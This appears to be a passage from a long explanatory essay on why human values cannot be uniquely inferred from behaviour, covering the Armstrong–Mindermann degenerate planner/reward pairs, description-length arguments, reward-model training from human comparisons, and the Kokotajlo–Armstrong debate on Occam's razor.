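When β = 0, the formula describes an indifferent planner whose choices vary. The default alone determines the pattern of choices, so any gap in value fits the behaviour.

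The first two rows show the trade-off between gap and noise from the previous section, which *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) examines in competitive games. This trade-off leaves the size of the gap open but not its direction, because the person prefers coffee in both rows. A default is more damaging because it leaves the direction open too. In the third row, the person prefers tea but drinks coffee by default.

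Rawat and Rust begin their inference by setting the log-odds of two actions equal to the difference between the actions' values. In the formula above, this means β = 1 and a default of zero.

### Defaults and attention in the training of reward models

AI developers make the same choice when they train language models on human comparisons. A person sees two answers and picks the better one. Developers then fit a *reward model*, a program that gives each answer a score, so that the differences between scores predict the choices. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the log-odds of choosing one answer over the other equal to the difference in their scores. It therefore treats an even split between two answers as evidence that they are about equally good.

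Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that an even split can also mean that people failed to notice an important difference. For example, two answers may be equally fluent, but one may contain an error that takes effort to find. Xing's model uses the formula above with a separate β and a separate default for each comparison. β represents how much attention the rater gives to the relevant difference, and the default covers effects such as the order or format of the answers. The reward is the judgement the rater would reach after taking in everything relevant.

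Xing assumes the formula. Its shape comes from the theory of rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of examining something against the effort it takes, but Xing derives it from that theory only in a special case. In other cases, it is a simplified description of how raters behave.

Within this model, Xing proves a counterpart of Theorem 1. For any values of the answers and any β of zero or more for each comparison, the formula reproduces every choice probability exactly if each default is set to the observed log-odds minus β times the gap in value. Since β cannot be negative, the model excludes raters who deliberately pick the answer they value less, but a large enough default produces the same choices. More votes of the same kind, or a larger reward model, cannot settle which values are right.

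Ruling out defaults makes the data partly informative. The values must then match the majority preference on every pair, so a reward of zero for every answer fits only if all the votes split evenly. But the data don't determine how far apart the values are, as long as β can differ between comparisons. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer answer A to B, and 90 per cent prefer B to C. Values of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C fit, but so do 100, 1 and 0 if the raters almost entirely missed how much better A was.

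Inattentive raters provide little information even when β is known and there is no default. Finding out which of two answers is better, with at most a 5 per cent chance of error, then takes at least 3.24/(βδ)² votes, where δ is the gap in value between the answers. That is 324 votes if βδ is 0.1 and 32,400 if it is 0.01. If β is zero, no number of votes is enough.

Uneven attention can also make the standard method rank answers wrongly even when most raters are right about every pair. In Xing's example, A is better than B and B is better than C. About 60 per cent of raters prefer A to B, about 60 per cent prefer A to C, and about 88 per cent prefer B to C. The Bradley–Terry model gives B the highest score because B beats C by such a wide margin.

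Xing looked for signs of this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of language models. If one score per model explained the votes, the log-odds around any loop of comparisons, such as A against B, B against C and C against A, would add up to zero apart from chance. In 15,001 votes on 32 models, 4.2 per cent of the variation did not fit any set of scores, compared with an average of 2.5 per cent in simulations where scores explained everything. Chance would produce a gap that large less than 1 per cent of the time.

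Uneven attention could produce this result, but Xing acknowledges that combining votes from people with different tastes, or on different questions, could too. The result also weakened when ties counted as half a win for each side. The result is decent evidence against a single set of scores but only weak evidence about the cause.

In a second data set, 25 people judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true gap in every trial. The participants differed by a factor of six in how strongly their choices responded to the gap. They also answered faster when it was large, averaging 1.4 seconds at the largest gap and 2.2 seconds when there was none. Response times therefore contained information about the size of the gap that the choices almost entirely lacked.

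Xing recommends recording response times when people compare answers. These times could help distinguish answers that are close in value from answers whose difference raters missed. But a response time is also behaviour, so its meaning depends on the planner. A quick choice may come from a large gap in value or from a strong habit. In the experiment with the bars, the researchers could check how speed related to the gap because they had set the gap themselves. Nobody has set the gap between two answers from a language model, so the relationship remains an assumption about the rater.

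## Why the indifferent planner is short to describe

An observer who has to favour some planners over others needs a reason. Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, seems to provide one that requires no assumptions about people.

Applying the razor requires a measure of simplicity. Armstrong used description length, K, which is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces an object. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) compares two strings of a million digits. A string of a million ones can be described very briefly, as "one million ones". A record of a million coin tosses would probably need about a million bits, because it has no pattern that a program could exploit.

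Almost all strings, like the coin tosses, have no program much shorter than themselves, as *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) points out, because there are too few short programs to produce them all. Fewer than one string in 500 has a program at least ten bits shorter than itself.

### Why a preference for simplicity usually works

A scientist can fit any experimental results perfectly with a lookup table that lists them. Lattimore and Hutter note that such tables tend to predict worse than a simple rule that fits the same data. If the sky has been blue for a thousand years, an observer who prefers short descriptions expects blue tomorrow, because "blue until today and green afterwards" takes longer to state than "always blue".

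In a small example, Lattimore and Hutter take the sixteen strings of four binary digits and label each one with its first digit. A learner sees some of the labels, adopts the shortest rule that fits them, and uses it to guess the rest. If coin tosses decide which labels the learner sees, it will very probably find the right rule. But if it sees only the labels of the eight strings beginning with 0, it will probably adopt the rule that every label is 0 and get the other eight wrong. Seeing any one of those eight labels would have refuted this rule.

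Statisticians use a version of Occam's razor when they fit a curve to noisy measurements. They penalise complicated curves. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains that a curve chosen only because it fits the data closely will generally be far from the function that produced the data.

In all of these cases, the competing rules disagree about something the observer has not seen yet. When a new observation contradicts a rule, the observer has to drop the rule or add an exception, which makes the rule longer. Compatible pairs never disagree about behaviour, so no observation can require an exception in one but not another. The observer can only use the razor to compare the lengths the pairs already have.

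### Building the empty answer from any other answer

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, an early version of their paper, write the degenerate pairs as short programs. For the person who drinks coffee, tea and coffee, the programs would look roughly like this:

```
policy(time):              tea if time is noon, otherwise coffee

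indifferent(time, R):      policy(time)
zero(time, drink):         0

greedy(time, R):           the drink with the highest R(time, drink)
following(time, drink):    1 if drink is policy(time), otherwise 0
```

The indifferent planner receives a reward function R but never uses it. For a real person, the first line would become a very long program, but the other four would stay the same. A degenerate pair is therefore only slightly longer than the policy.

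The other half of the argument is that no compatible pair can be much shorter than the policy. Running the planner on the reward returns the policy, so a program for any compatible pair becomes a program for the policy with one more instruction. Proposition 7 of the published paper combines the two halves. It uses the first five of these operations to build the degenerate pairs, and the sixth to negate them:

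| Operation | Starts from | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Run the planner on the reward | (p, R) | the policy p(R) |
| Make a planner that always returns the policy | π | p_π |
| Attach the zero reward | p | (p, 0) |
| Make a reward for doing what the policy does | π | R_π |
| Attach the greedy planner | R | (p_g, R) |
| Negate both parts | (p, R) | (−p, −R) |

Start with the compatible pair that has the shortest description, whatever it is, and call it (p\*, R\*). Running its planner on its reward gives the policy π. Turning π into a planner gives p_π, and attaching the zero reward gives the empty answer:

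(p\*, R\*) → π → p_π → (p_π, 0).

Let c be the largest number of bits that this chain can add to the description of any pair. Then

K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p\*, R\*) + c.

The empty answer is a compatible pair, so it cannot be shorter than the shortest compatible pair. Its length is therefore between K(p\*, R\*) and K(p\*, R\*) + c.

The policy-following reward needs a chain of the same length:

(p\*, R\*) → π → R_π → (p_g, R_π).

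Negating both parts of the result gives (−p_g, −R_π). Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language *c-reasonable* if each of these three chains, and negation on its own, adds at most c bits. In such a language, all three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the shortest compatible pair.

No program can compute description lengths in general, but the proof doesn't require their values, because it shows only that one length cannot exceed another by more than c. Armstrong stresses in his shorter version of the proof that c does not depend on the policy. If a person's behaviour is more complicated, the shortest pair that fits it is longer, but the empty answer is still at most c bits longer than that pair.

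Proposition 7 would hold even if the intended pair were the shortest of all. In that case, the shortest program for the empty answer might work out what the person values, use the person's biases to compute what they would do, and then discard the values and report zero. This program would contain a complete account of the person's values and still be at most c bits longer than the intended pair. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture (Conjecture 9) that the intended pair is not among the shortest.

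### What a few bits are worth

To use description length as evidence, an observer must convert it into probability. The *universal prior* in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* gives a hypothesis H the weight 2^(−K(H)), so each additional bit halves the weight. This is like writing a program by tossing a coin for each bit, where the chance of producing a particular program of k bits is 2^(−k).

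| Difference in length | Odds in favour of the shorter description |
|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2 to 1 |
| 10 bits | about 1,000 to 1 |
| 20 bits | about 1 million to 1 |
| 100 bits | about 10³⁰ to 1 |

Observing the person's behaviour doesn't change these odds, so the size of c matters a great deal. If the shortest pair takes a billion bits, adding 20 more increases its length by only two millionths of a per cent but changes the odds by a factor of about a million.

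Armstrong and Mindermann leave it to intuition how small c must be for a language to count as reasonable. As a rough guide, the Python code that turns a policy into an indifferent planner can be as short as `lambda s,R:pi(s)`, which is 16 characters, or 128 bits at eight bits per character. A more compact notation would need fewer bits.

If the empty answer were 128 bits longer than the intended pair, the razor would favour the intended pair by about 3 × 10³⁸ to 1, and Proposition 7 would still be true. If instead the intended pair were 1,000 bits longer than the shortest pair, and c were 128, the empty answer would be at least 872 bits shorter than the intended pair, and the razor would favour the empty answer by at least 2⁸⁷² to 1. Both cases are consistent with everything that Armstrong and Mindermann prove, so which answer the razor favours depends on the length of the intended pair.

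The universal prior gives the zero reward more weight than any other reward that could be paired with the indifferent planner. A reward function that takes 100 more bits to describe gets about 10³⁰ times less weight.

One reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's conference submission objected that the constant could be large, because one number had to satisfy several conditions, and asked for an upper bound. The submission and the early version of the paper both contain a weaker theorem than Proposition 7. It shows that the degenerate pairs are at most 4C bits longer than the policy, where C is that constant. Only a limited number of programs are this short, so if a set contains far more compatible pairs than that, the degenerate pairs must be among its shortest members.

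The drinks example shows the weakness of counting. With the 64 reward functions considered earlier, there are 64 × 8⁶³ = 2¹⁹⁵ compatible pairs. Suppose the policy takes three bits, one per drink, and C is 10. The degenerate pairs then take at most 43 bits, and by the theorem's count there are fewer than 2⁴³ programs of that length or less. The degenerate pairs are therefore among the shortest 2^(−152) of all compatible pairs, but almost nine trillion other pairs could still be shorter. Proposition 7 avoids this by comparing each degenerate pair directly with the shortest compatible pair. It still depends on the constant, though, and the published paper doesn't provide the number the reviewer requested.

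### The intended pair and its opposite

Proposition 8 compares the intended pair with its negation. In a c-reasonable language, negating any pair adds at most c bits:

K(−p, −R) ≤ K(p, R) + c.

Negating the result again restores the original pair, because the minus signs cancel. The inequality therefore holds in the other direction too:

K(p, R) ≤ K(−p, −R) + c.

The two lengths differ by at most c bits. This holds for every pair, including the intended one, however long it is. Simplicity can therefore favour either the intended pair or its opposite over the other by a factor of at most 2^c. The two need not be equally likely, so if the minus signs add ten bits, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the pair without them.

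Which pair has the shorter description can depend on convention. Engineers often describe a task by a cost to minimise instead of a reward to maximise. Suppose an engineer's shortest program for someone's behaviour assigns a cost to each action and picks the action with the lowest cost. If the costs are read as rewards, the program describes a person who seeks out what they value least. Someone has to specify that the numbers are costs, because the program would run the same way if they were rewards.

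For the intended pair and its opposite, c is only the length added by two minus signs, which is likely to be small in most languages. So Proposition 8 puts a firmer limit on the razor than Proposition 7, and it doesn't rely on any conjecture about how complicated people are. But it shows only that the razor can't strongly favour one of the two opposites over the other. An observer who knew that the person is usually better than chance at getting what they want could tell the two apart, though that is an assumption about the planner.

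### The choice of programming language

The length of a description depends on the programming language used. According to Lattimore and Hutter, switching from one general-purpose language to another changes the length by at most a constant, which is the same for every object described. The constant is roughly the length of a translator, because a program in the new language can consist of the translator followed by the old program.

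This constant usually matters little for long objects. If one description of a long record is a million bits shorter than another, a translator of a few thousand bits cannot reverse the comparison. But the constant matters a great deal for short objects. According to *LT^2C^2* (2013), every sequence has the lowest possible complexity on some machine. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) states that for any two strings of unequal complexity, one can construct a machine that reverses which one is more complex.

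A person's policy has a very long description, but every compatible pair has to encode that policy, so its length doesn't make the comparison between pairs any safer. The comparison depends on what remains, which can be as little as c bits, and a change of language can easily alter a difference that small.

In the early version of their paper, Armstrong and Mindermann concede that some specially designed languages make the intended pair extremely short. Suppose one instruction, H, produces the intended pair. The empty answer is then only slightly longer, because a program can run H's planner on H's reward, make a planner that always returns the result, and attach the zero reward. Proposition 7 still holds, with the same c, if the language can express these operations briefly. To define H, the language's designer would also need to know the intended pair already.

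A designer could rank the empty answer far lower only by choosing a language in which the operations take long programs to write. Any general-purpose language can express each operation with a program of fixed length, so c is always finite, but an awkward language could make it a billion bits. A language that could not express a planner that ignores its reward would exclude the empty answer completely, but its grammar would then impose a rule about how planners must behave.

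Computer scientists have looked for a principled way to choose the language. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) discusses an attempt by Müller, who supposed that machines simulate one another with probabilities set by the lengths of the translators between them. He hoped that these probabilities would settle into a stable distribution that identified the natural machines, but no such distribution exists. Another proposal accepts a language only if short translators connect it with a reference language in both directions, but choosing the reference language raises the same problem.

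Armstrong and Mindermann's definition of a c-reasonable language requires less than this. A language qualifies if it has short code for running a function, ignoring an input, writing a zero, comparing two actions, picking the largest number and changing a sign. Programmers use these operations constantly, so it is hard to think of a practical language in which they need long code. The definition cannot supply a threshold for "short", and the odds are very sensitive to that threshold.

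### Counting running time

A program's description length doesn't depend on how long the program runs. This might seem to favour the degenerate pairs unfairly, since some of them are very inefficient. To choose an action, the greedy planner looks up the reward of every available action, and for each one the policy-following reward runs the whole policy to check whether the action matches the policy's choice. With a thousand actions available, the pair runs the policy a thousand times to make one choice.

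In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures that penalise slow programs. Kt adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the programs for the planner and the reward, while KT adds the running time itself. Suppose running the policy once takes a billion steps. The greedy pair then takes about a trillion. With logarithms to base 2, the extra time adds about 10 to its Kt score but about 999 billion to its KT score.

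The indifferent planner avoids this problem because it runs the policy once and doesn't use the reward, so its running time is almost the same as the policy's. No compatible pair can do much better, because running the pair also computes the policy. A penalty on time may favour a long, fast program for the policy over a short, slow one, but the indifferent planner can use the new program, so it neither gains nor loses.

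Armstrong and Mindermann also make the argument work for the greedy pair, provided the planner has access to the reward function's source code. They modify the greedy planner so that it first checks whether this code has the form "run this policy, and return 1 if the action matches". If so, it runs the policy once and returns the policy's action. If not, it tries every action as before. The modified planner always makes the same choices as the original, but it is fast when the reward function has this form, which is the only case the argument needs. Their proof, which they only sketch, also covers the negated greedy pair.

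A reader of Armstrong's repost suggested requiring that a planner and its reward produce behaviour quickly, and thought that a fully rational planner with every bias turned into a goal would fail this test. That may be right about planners that have to search through long plans, but the test does not rule out a planner that looks up an answer it already has.

### Penalising only the reward or only the planner

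Another proposal is to penalise complexity in only one part of the pair. Penalising only the reward selects the empty answer, because the zero reward is as simple as a reward can be. An observer interested only in values might still favour this rule and let the planner be as complicated as necessary. Another reader of the repost argued along these lines that people's values may be fairly simple even if their biases are not. Penalising only the planner selects the policy-following reward, because the greedy planner is very short.

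The same reader proposed a score for each pair of planner and reward. A pair gains points if it predicts the person's behaviour and if its reward alone favours the actions the person took over those they did not take. It loses points for a complicated planner and more points for a complicated reward.

In the drinks example, we can measure the second aim by adding the values of the drinks taken and subtracting those of the drinks refused. The policy-following reward scores 3, the intended reward scores 1 and the zero reward scores 0. The policy-following reward is no harder to describe than the intended one, because "coffee, except at noon" is about as long as "tea, except in the morning". Its planner is shorter because it has no evening habit. The policy-following reward therefore scores higher overall than the intended one, however the observer weights the four parts of the score. If the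 penalty on complicated rewards is heavy enough, the zero reward scores higher than both.

### Requiring a balance

The degenerate pairs put nearly all the complexity in either the planner or the reward. Some people therefore suggested to Armstrong and Mindermann that the planner and the reward should have similar complexity. This rule excludes all three standard degenerate pairs.

It does not exclude a hybrid planner that is indifferent in some situations and greedy in the others. Any simple rule can divide the situations, such as whether a situation's number in some list is even or odd. The planner then contains part of the policy, and the reward contains the rest. An observer who wanted nine tenths of the complexity in the planner could choose a rule that makes it indifferent in nine situations out of ten.

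Armstrong and Mindermann claim only that there is no reason to think a sensible pair would be simpler than this one, not that this is the simplest pair that meets the requirement. The hybrid may be long to describe if the observer measures the planner and the reward separately. One person's behaviour in even-numbered situations probably has a lot in common with their behaviour in odd-numbered ones, so each half might need most of the program for the whole policy. The two parts would still be balanced, but together they could be almost twice as long as that program.

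A different construction avoids the duplication by cutting the text of the shortest policy program in half. The planner stores one half, and the values of the reward function encode the other as a string of digits. The planner reads the digits, joins the halves and runs the result. The planner and reward are about equally long, and together they are only slightly longer than the policy program. The values in this reward are pieces of code, unrelated to what the person wants.

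Armstrong and Mindermann write that most of the suggestions of this kind they heard came from a wish to escape the result, not from a principled understanding of planners and rewards. They expect similar tricks to work against many other measures of complexity, but they do not prove this in general.

In practice, machine-learning researchers use *regularisation*, a penalty on something easy to calculate, such as the size of a neural network's parameters. Shah, in his introduction to Armstrong's repost, cautions that the proof is specific to description length and does not clearly extend to every form of regularisation, though he takes it as a sign that regularisation would fail too. If the planner is a neural network that takes the reward as an input, and the penalty falls on large connections, then setting the connections from the reward to zero lowers the penalty. But the network then has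 to store the whole policy without using the reward, which may require larger connections elsewhere. Which effect is larger depends on the network and the data, so it would have to be tested by experiment.

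## Whether the sensible explanation takes longer to describe

By Proposition 7, the empty answer is at most c bits longer than the shortest compatible pair, but the proposition doesn't give the length of the intended pair. If the intended pair is the shortest, anyone who applies Occam's razor strictly will choose it. Armstrong and Mindermann expect that it is not. They conjecture (Conjecture 9) that for any human policy and any reasonable programming language, no "reasonable" compatible pair has a description length close to the minimum. A "reasonable" pair is one that agrees with human judgements about rationality.

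They do not try to prove it. A proof would need a formal definition of a reasonable pair, and anyone with that definition could probably program a computer to find the pair that fits it best, which would solve the original problem. Their arguments are therefore mostly qualitative.

### Why the intended pair might be long

The intended pair has to specify the size of every bias. In an experiment by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, which Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*. The pair has to give the strength of this effect for each person and each product, not just note that people are prone to it. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, for example. Armstrong and Mindermann compare people's ability to judge one another's mistakes to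 social skills, which also come easily to people but are very hard to write as a program.

But the policy already contains much of this detail, since it determines what each person would pay for the chocolate after seeing any number. The intended pair also specifies which part of that payment is a mistake, so the conjecture depends on this addition needing a long description even for someone who already knows the policy.

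Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation has a long description because human judgements of rationality vary so much. Miller compared how Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour and found systematic differences. Slovic and Tversky studied the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people's answers conflict with the standard theory of rational choice. People disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds when the experimenters argued for one side. The order of questions in a survey can also change how people describe their values. A particular split of behaviour into values and mistakes therefore contains information about whoever made it, including their culture, their personality and how they were asked.

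This variety shows that many different pairs count as reasonable, but not that all of them are long. Picking one of a thousand reasonable pairs takes only about ten bits, and an observer who would accept any of them could take the shortest.

The remaining argument is that philosophers have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to get from behaviour to values. The most explicit proposal is the economists' *revealed preference*, which treats whatever people choose as what they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann consider it an acceptable approximation in many cases, but point out that someone who fails to reach an achievable goal did not necessarily want to fail. They describe the long failure to find a simple method as indicative rather than as a proof.

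### Bias as extra information

Armstrong had already made a more exact argument in a 2017 blog post, comparing what an observer could compute from each pair. The observer could compute only the person's behaviour from the indifferent planner and the zero reward, because no choice is a mistake if everything is worth zero. A perfectly rational planner with a matching reward also gives the behaviour and no mistakes. The intended pair gives the behaviour and how far each action falls short of the best one. Armstrong expected this large amount of extra information to make the intended pair's description longer.

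In their 2018 paper, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the shortfall by regret and note that each of the three standard degenerate pairs gives the same regret at every step. A short program can produce constant regret, whereas a real person's regret under the intended pair would vary from one situation to the next.

Let B be the *bias function*, which gives the person's regret in every situation. Anyone with a program for the intended pair can compute both the policy π and B from it with a few more instructions, so

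K(p, R) ≥ K(π, B) − a constant.

So if describing π and B together takes much longer than describing π alone, the intended pair must also take much longer to describe than the policy. But if a short program can compute B from π, describing both takes barely longer than describing π alone, and the argument fails.

Armstrong and Mindermann's conference submission made this a formal assumption, requiring that describing π and B together take more than 5C bits longer than describing π alone, where C was the constant in its theorem. The reviewer who had asked for an upper bound on the constant called the assumption strong and unjustified, and thought the factor of 5 was there to make the proof work. The authors' response persuaded the reviewer, who raised the paper's score. The published paper presents the claim as a conjecture.

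### The Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, disputed the conjecture in a reply on the forum LessWrong on 7 October 2019, titled *Occam's Razor May Be Sufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (GreaterWrong, 2019). He accepts that the degenerate pairs are always nearly as short as the shortest pair, but proposes the *Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis*, that the intended pair happens to be the simplest way to generate the policy.

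If the hypothesis is true, an observer who searched all programs from shortest to longest would find the intended pair before the empty answer, because the empty answer needs everything in the intended pair plus instructions to discard the values.

Kokotajlo argues that none of the three supports for Conjecture 9 counts against this hypothesis. The intended pair is complicated, but so is every other account of the behaviour, since a large and messy neural network produces it in a very varied environment. The question is therefore whether some other account is shorter.

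He also denies that containing more information requires a longer description. Many programs generate any given policy, so each program contains information that the policy does not, namely which of those programs it is. This is true even of the shortest program, whose length is by definition the policy's description length. Similarly, "twenty nines" is shorter than the number written out in digits, but also contains information about how to spell "nine".

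Armstrong replied that the spelling is visible only to someone who looks at the text of the program. His argument uses only what an observer can compute from a planner and a reward, whatever program produced them. He compared the two pairs to compressed files. One file unpacks into a picture, which corresponds to the policy. The other unpacks into the same picture and a second, complicated one, which corresponds to the person's biases. If the second picture is at least partly independent of the first, the file containing both has to be larger.

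Kokotajlo answered that this assumes what Armstrong needed to show. If the intended pair is the shortest way to generate the policy, the pictures are not independent, and a file containing both is hardly larger than a file containing one. Armstrong conceded that there might be a simple way to construct the bias function from the policy, but he said that this claim needed support and that it counted as evidence against the claim that nobody had yet found one.

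That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a construction can be simple to describe but impossible to carry out. If somebody knew the whole policy and its description length, a short program could run every program of that length in parallel until one produced the policy. If the hypothesis is true, the program it finds contains the intended planner and reward, and a few more instructions might extract them. No computer could finish this search for a policy of a billion bits, so we should expect people to have failed whether or not Kokotajlo is right. He made the related point that nobody finds physical laws by checking all possible programs in order of length.

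The first commenter on Kokotajlo's post argued that the hypothesis was improbable. If N pairs have about the same description length as the intended one, and N is very large, the chance that the intended pair is the shortest is about 1/N, which is practically zero. Kokotajlo objected that the pairs are not all equally likely to be the shortest. Adding a pointless twist to a theory produces another of similar length, but the new theory is always longer because it contains the original. This argument rules out rivals built from the intended pair, which include the degenerate pairs if his hypothesis is true, but not a short account that doesn't use the intended pair.

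### The comparison with the laws of physics

Kokotajlo's other objection is that the argument proves too much, since it would apply equally to physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe, E, by finding initial conditions C and laws L such that L(C) = E. The laws correspond to the planner, the initial conditions to the reward, and the history to the policy. Physics has degenerate pairs too. C could be empty, with a single law that E happens, or C could already contain all of E, with laws that do nothing.

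By the reasoning behind Proposition 7, both of these pairs are at most slightly longer than the shortest. The arguments for Conjecture 9 also apply, because the true laws and initial conditions are complicated, they contain information that the events alone do not, and physicists have not yet found them all. If these arguments are good, Occam's razor cannot identify the laws of nature. Kokotajlo thinks this could be true, but predicts that these arguments would not persuade most philosophers of science.

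To show what could go wrong, he asks whether anyone would have launched nuclear weapons if somebody had posted the launch codes on the internet. A physicist would answer by changing the initial conditions and applying the same laws. Under the law that E happens, changing the conditions makes no difference, so we would conclude that posting the codes would have been harmless. Similarly, if we use the indifferent planner to predict what someone would do if they valued different things, it always returns what they actually did.

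The first commenter agreed that the argument applies to physics, but distinguished prediction from *counterfactuals*, which are questions about what would have happened if something had been different. An observer who only wants to predict events can use a degenerate pair, because the pair gives correct predictions. Counterfactuals require the split into laws and conditions, and the commenter accepted that choosing the split by simplicity and accuracy alone probably would not give usable answers. If it did, it would be because physics really does work by simple rules that stay the same whatever the state of the world. The commenter would be "astonished" to find a reward inside people that worked in a comparable way.

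Another commenter pointed out that we can answer many counterfactual questions without splitting the policy into a planner and a reward. If we give a program that predicts events a record in which the codes appear online, it can predict what happens next. We can use a person's policy in the same way, for example to predict whether they would drink tea if the café ran out of coffee. We need a planner and a reward only for questions about the values themselves, such as whether the person would be better off with tea.

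Armstrong used this difference in his answer. Physicists want to know what happens in this world and in others that might have existed, which corresponds to finding the policy. With unlimited intelligence and data, they could learn all of this. An observer with the same advantages would know everything a person would ever do, but would still have to decide which actions were mistakes. For Armstrong, describing someone as a planner and a reward is a way of treating them that we choose for a purpose, not a natural fact about the world. Kokotajlo replied that physicists who knew every event would still want to separate laws from initial conditions.

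As another commenter pointed out, the comparison also fails because a history of the universe gives far more evidence about the laws of physics than a policy gives about its planner. The laws turn the state of the universe at one moment into its state at the next, so a history contains a huge number of examples of the laws applied to different inputs. A policy contains only one output of the planner, for one reward. A general law helps keep a program for the history short, because the same law can produce every moment. A short program for a policy only has to run its planner on one reward, so a preference for short programs does little to favour the correct planner.

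Armstrong also answered Kokotajlo on the negated pair, whose description length is within c bits of the intended pair's, however long that is. Kokotajlo thought that if this defeated the razor, it would defeat it everywhere, since any theory can be given two reversals that cancel each other out. Armstrong took the razor's success in other fields as a sign that this one was different. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, he explains the difference with a joke theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Nobody can find evidence against the angels, but this hardly matters, because engineers would get the same results from either theory. Two accounts of a person's values can also make identical predictions, but a machine built to maximise one set of values may behave very differently from one built to maximise the other.

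A reader of the post pointed out an exception in physics. Someone who cared about the welfare of the angels might act differently depending on which of two theories they believed, even if both made the same predictions. When somebody intends to act on inferred values, the choice between such theories always matters.

### A thousand choices

A small example shows when each side would be right about the description lengths. Suppose a person makes 1,000 choices between two options, and people would agree 100 of them are mistakes. Listing the choices takes 1,000 bits. Saying which 100 are mistakes takes about 464 bits if the mistakes follow no pattern, because there are about 2⁴⁶⁴ ways to place them.

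Suppose a goal that takes 50 bits to state determines the better option in every choice. The goal and the list of mistakes then reproduce all the behaviour in about 514 bits. If no shorter account exists, the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis is true of this person, and the intended pair takes about 514 bits to describe. The empty answer needs the same 514 bits to compute the choices and a few more to discard the goal. If it needs 20 more, the razor favours the intended pair by about a million to one.

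The razor would also reject many accounts between these two. Suppose an observer thought that the person really wanted 50 of the 100 mistaken choices, with no pattern to which ones. Specifying which 50 would take another 96 bits, so the odds against any particular account of this kind would be about 10²⁹ to 1.

Suppose instead that a rule of habit, 300 bits long, generates all 1,000 choices, including the mistakes. Describing the empty answer takes 300 bits plus a small constant. A description of the intended pair must also identify which choices are mistakes. If the rule gives no information about which ones they are, this adds 464 bits, for a total of about 764.

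If the 50-bit goal still determines the better option in every choice, an observer can find the mistakes by checking where the habits depart from the goal, so describing the intended pair takes only about 50 bits more than describing the rule. But even 50 extra bits make the odds about 10¹⁵ to 1 in favour of the empty answer.

| | A goal and a list of mistakes is the shortest account | A habit rule is the shortest account |
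|---|---|---|
| Shortest description of the choices | 514 bits | 300 bits |
| Empty answer (p_π, 0) | 514 bits + a constant | 300 bits + a constant |
| Intended pair | 514 bits | up to 764 bits |
| Negated intended pair | 514 bits + a constant | up to 764 bits + a constant |

The negated pair remains a viable explanation in both columns. It describes someone who made 900 mistakes and got 100 choices right. Specifying which 900 of 1,000 choices were mistakes takes exactly as many bits as specifying which 100 were, so the negated pair is longer than the intended pair only by its two minus signs.

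The 514 bits also don't cover what the person would do with other values, which the intended planner has to determine. Each of the 100 mistakes might be a habit, so that the person would choose the same option whatever they valued, or a reversal, so that they would choose whichever option they valued less. The observed choice is the same in both cases. If all the mistakes are of one kind, specifying which takes about one bit, but if the kinds are mixed without any pattern, it can take up to 100 bits. The shortest description of the choices doesn't need those bits, so when there is no pattern, the intended pair would be longer than the empty answer even though a goal guides the behaviour.

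### Whether goals generate behaviour

Which column applies to people depends on whether their behaviour comes from goals, so that stating the goals shortens the description of what they do. They don't have to pursue the goals well. If there is no competing habit rule, including the 50-bit goal shortens the description as long as the person makes fewer than about 375 mistakes in 1,000 choices. But however well a goal fits, it doesn't belong in the shortest description if another mechanism generates the same choices in fewer bits.

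Nobody has measured this for a whole person. There are theoretical reasons to doubt that people have goals that a single reward function could represent. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences fail to capture the full meaning of human values, and that a utility function may ignore values that cannot be compared on a single scale. It treats these as limits of rational choice theory as a description of people. If that is right, a short account of human behaviour may contain many influences on choice but no single reward function.

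Kokotajlo himself suspects that Occam's razor is not enough. He expects better theories of the brain to introduce new concepts, so that the simplest account of someone's behaviour will have many parts and not divide neatly into a planner and a reward. People would then have to debate which parts a machine should be faithful to and which it should improve on, and he thinks the answer might depend on philosophical questions about what rationality is.

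He also describes a stranger way for his hypothesis to fail. The shortest program for his behaviour might leave out his mind and instead simulate a universe with simple laws until intelligent beings evolved there, simulated our universe and wrote out his policy in enormous flaming letters, which the program would then read. Such a program would be short but take extremely long to run, so he thinks a measure that penalises running time would suit a finite mind better. That penalty would rule out this program, but it would leave the empty answer about as close to the shortest pair as before.

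Even so, Kokotajlo thinks people sometimes use simplicity to judge what others want. Suppose someone says they want to help the poor but gives little, gives ineffectively, and gives mainly where others can see it. One explanation is that they do want to help, with a separate excuse for each of these facts. Another is that they want to be seen as someone who cares. Both fit the behaviour, but the second is much simpler, and many people would believe it for that reason. Kokotajlo claims only that the case doesn't count against his hypothesis. Both explanations assume that the person's actions serve some desire, so the comparison leaves out the explanation that they want nothing and would have acted this way regardless.

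## What a machine would do with the inferred reward

Suppose somebody builds a machine that serves the coffee and tea, and programs it to maximise one of the rewards that fit the person's behaviour. The machine does its own planning, so the person's planner no longer matters. Every candidate reward accounts for the same three drinks, but the machine would serve different drinks under each one.

| Reward the machine maximises | Drinks it serves | Value to the person, if the intended values are right | Machine's regret |
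|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reward, R | coffee, tea, tea | 3 | 0 |
| Policy-following reward, R_π | coffee, tea, coffee | 2 | 1 |
| Its negative, −R_π | tea, coffee, tea | 1 | 2 |
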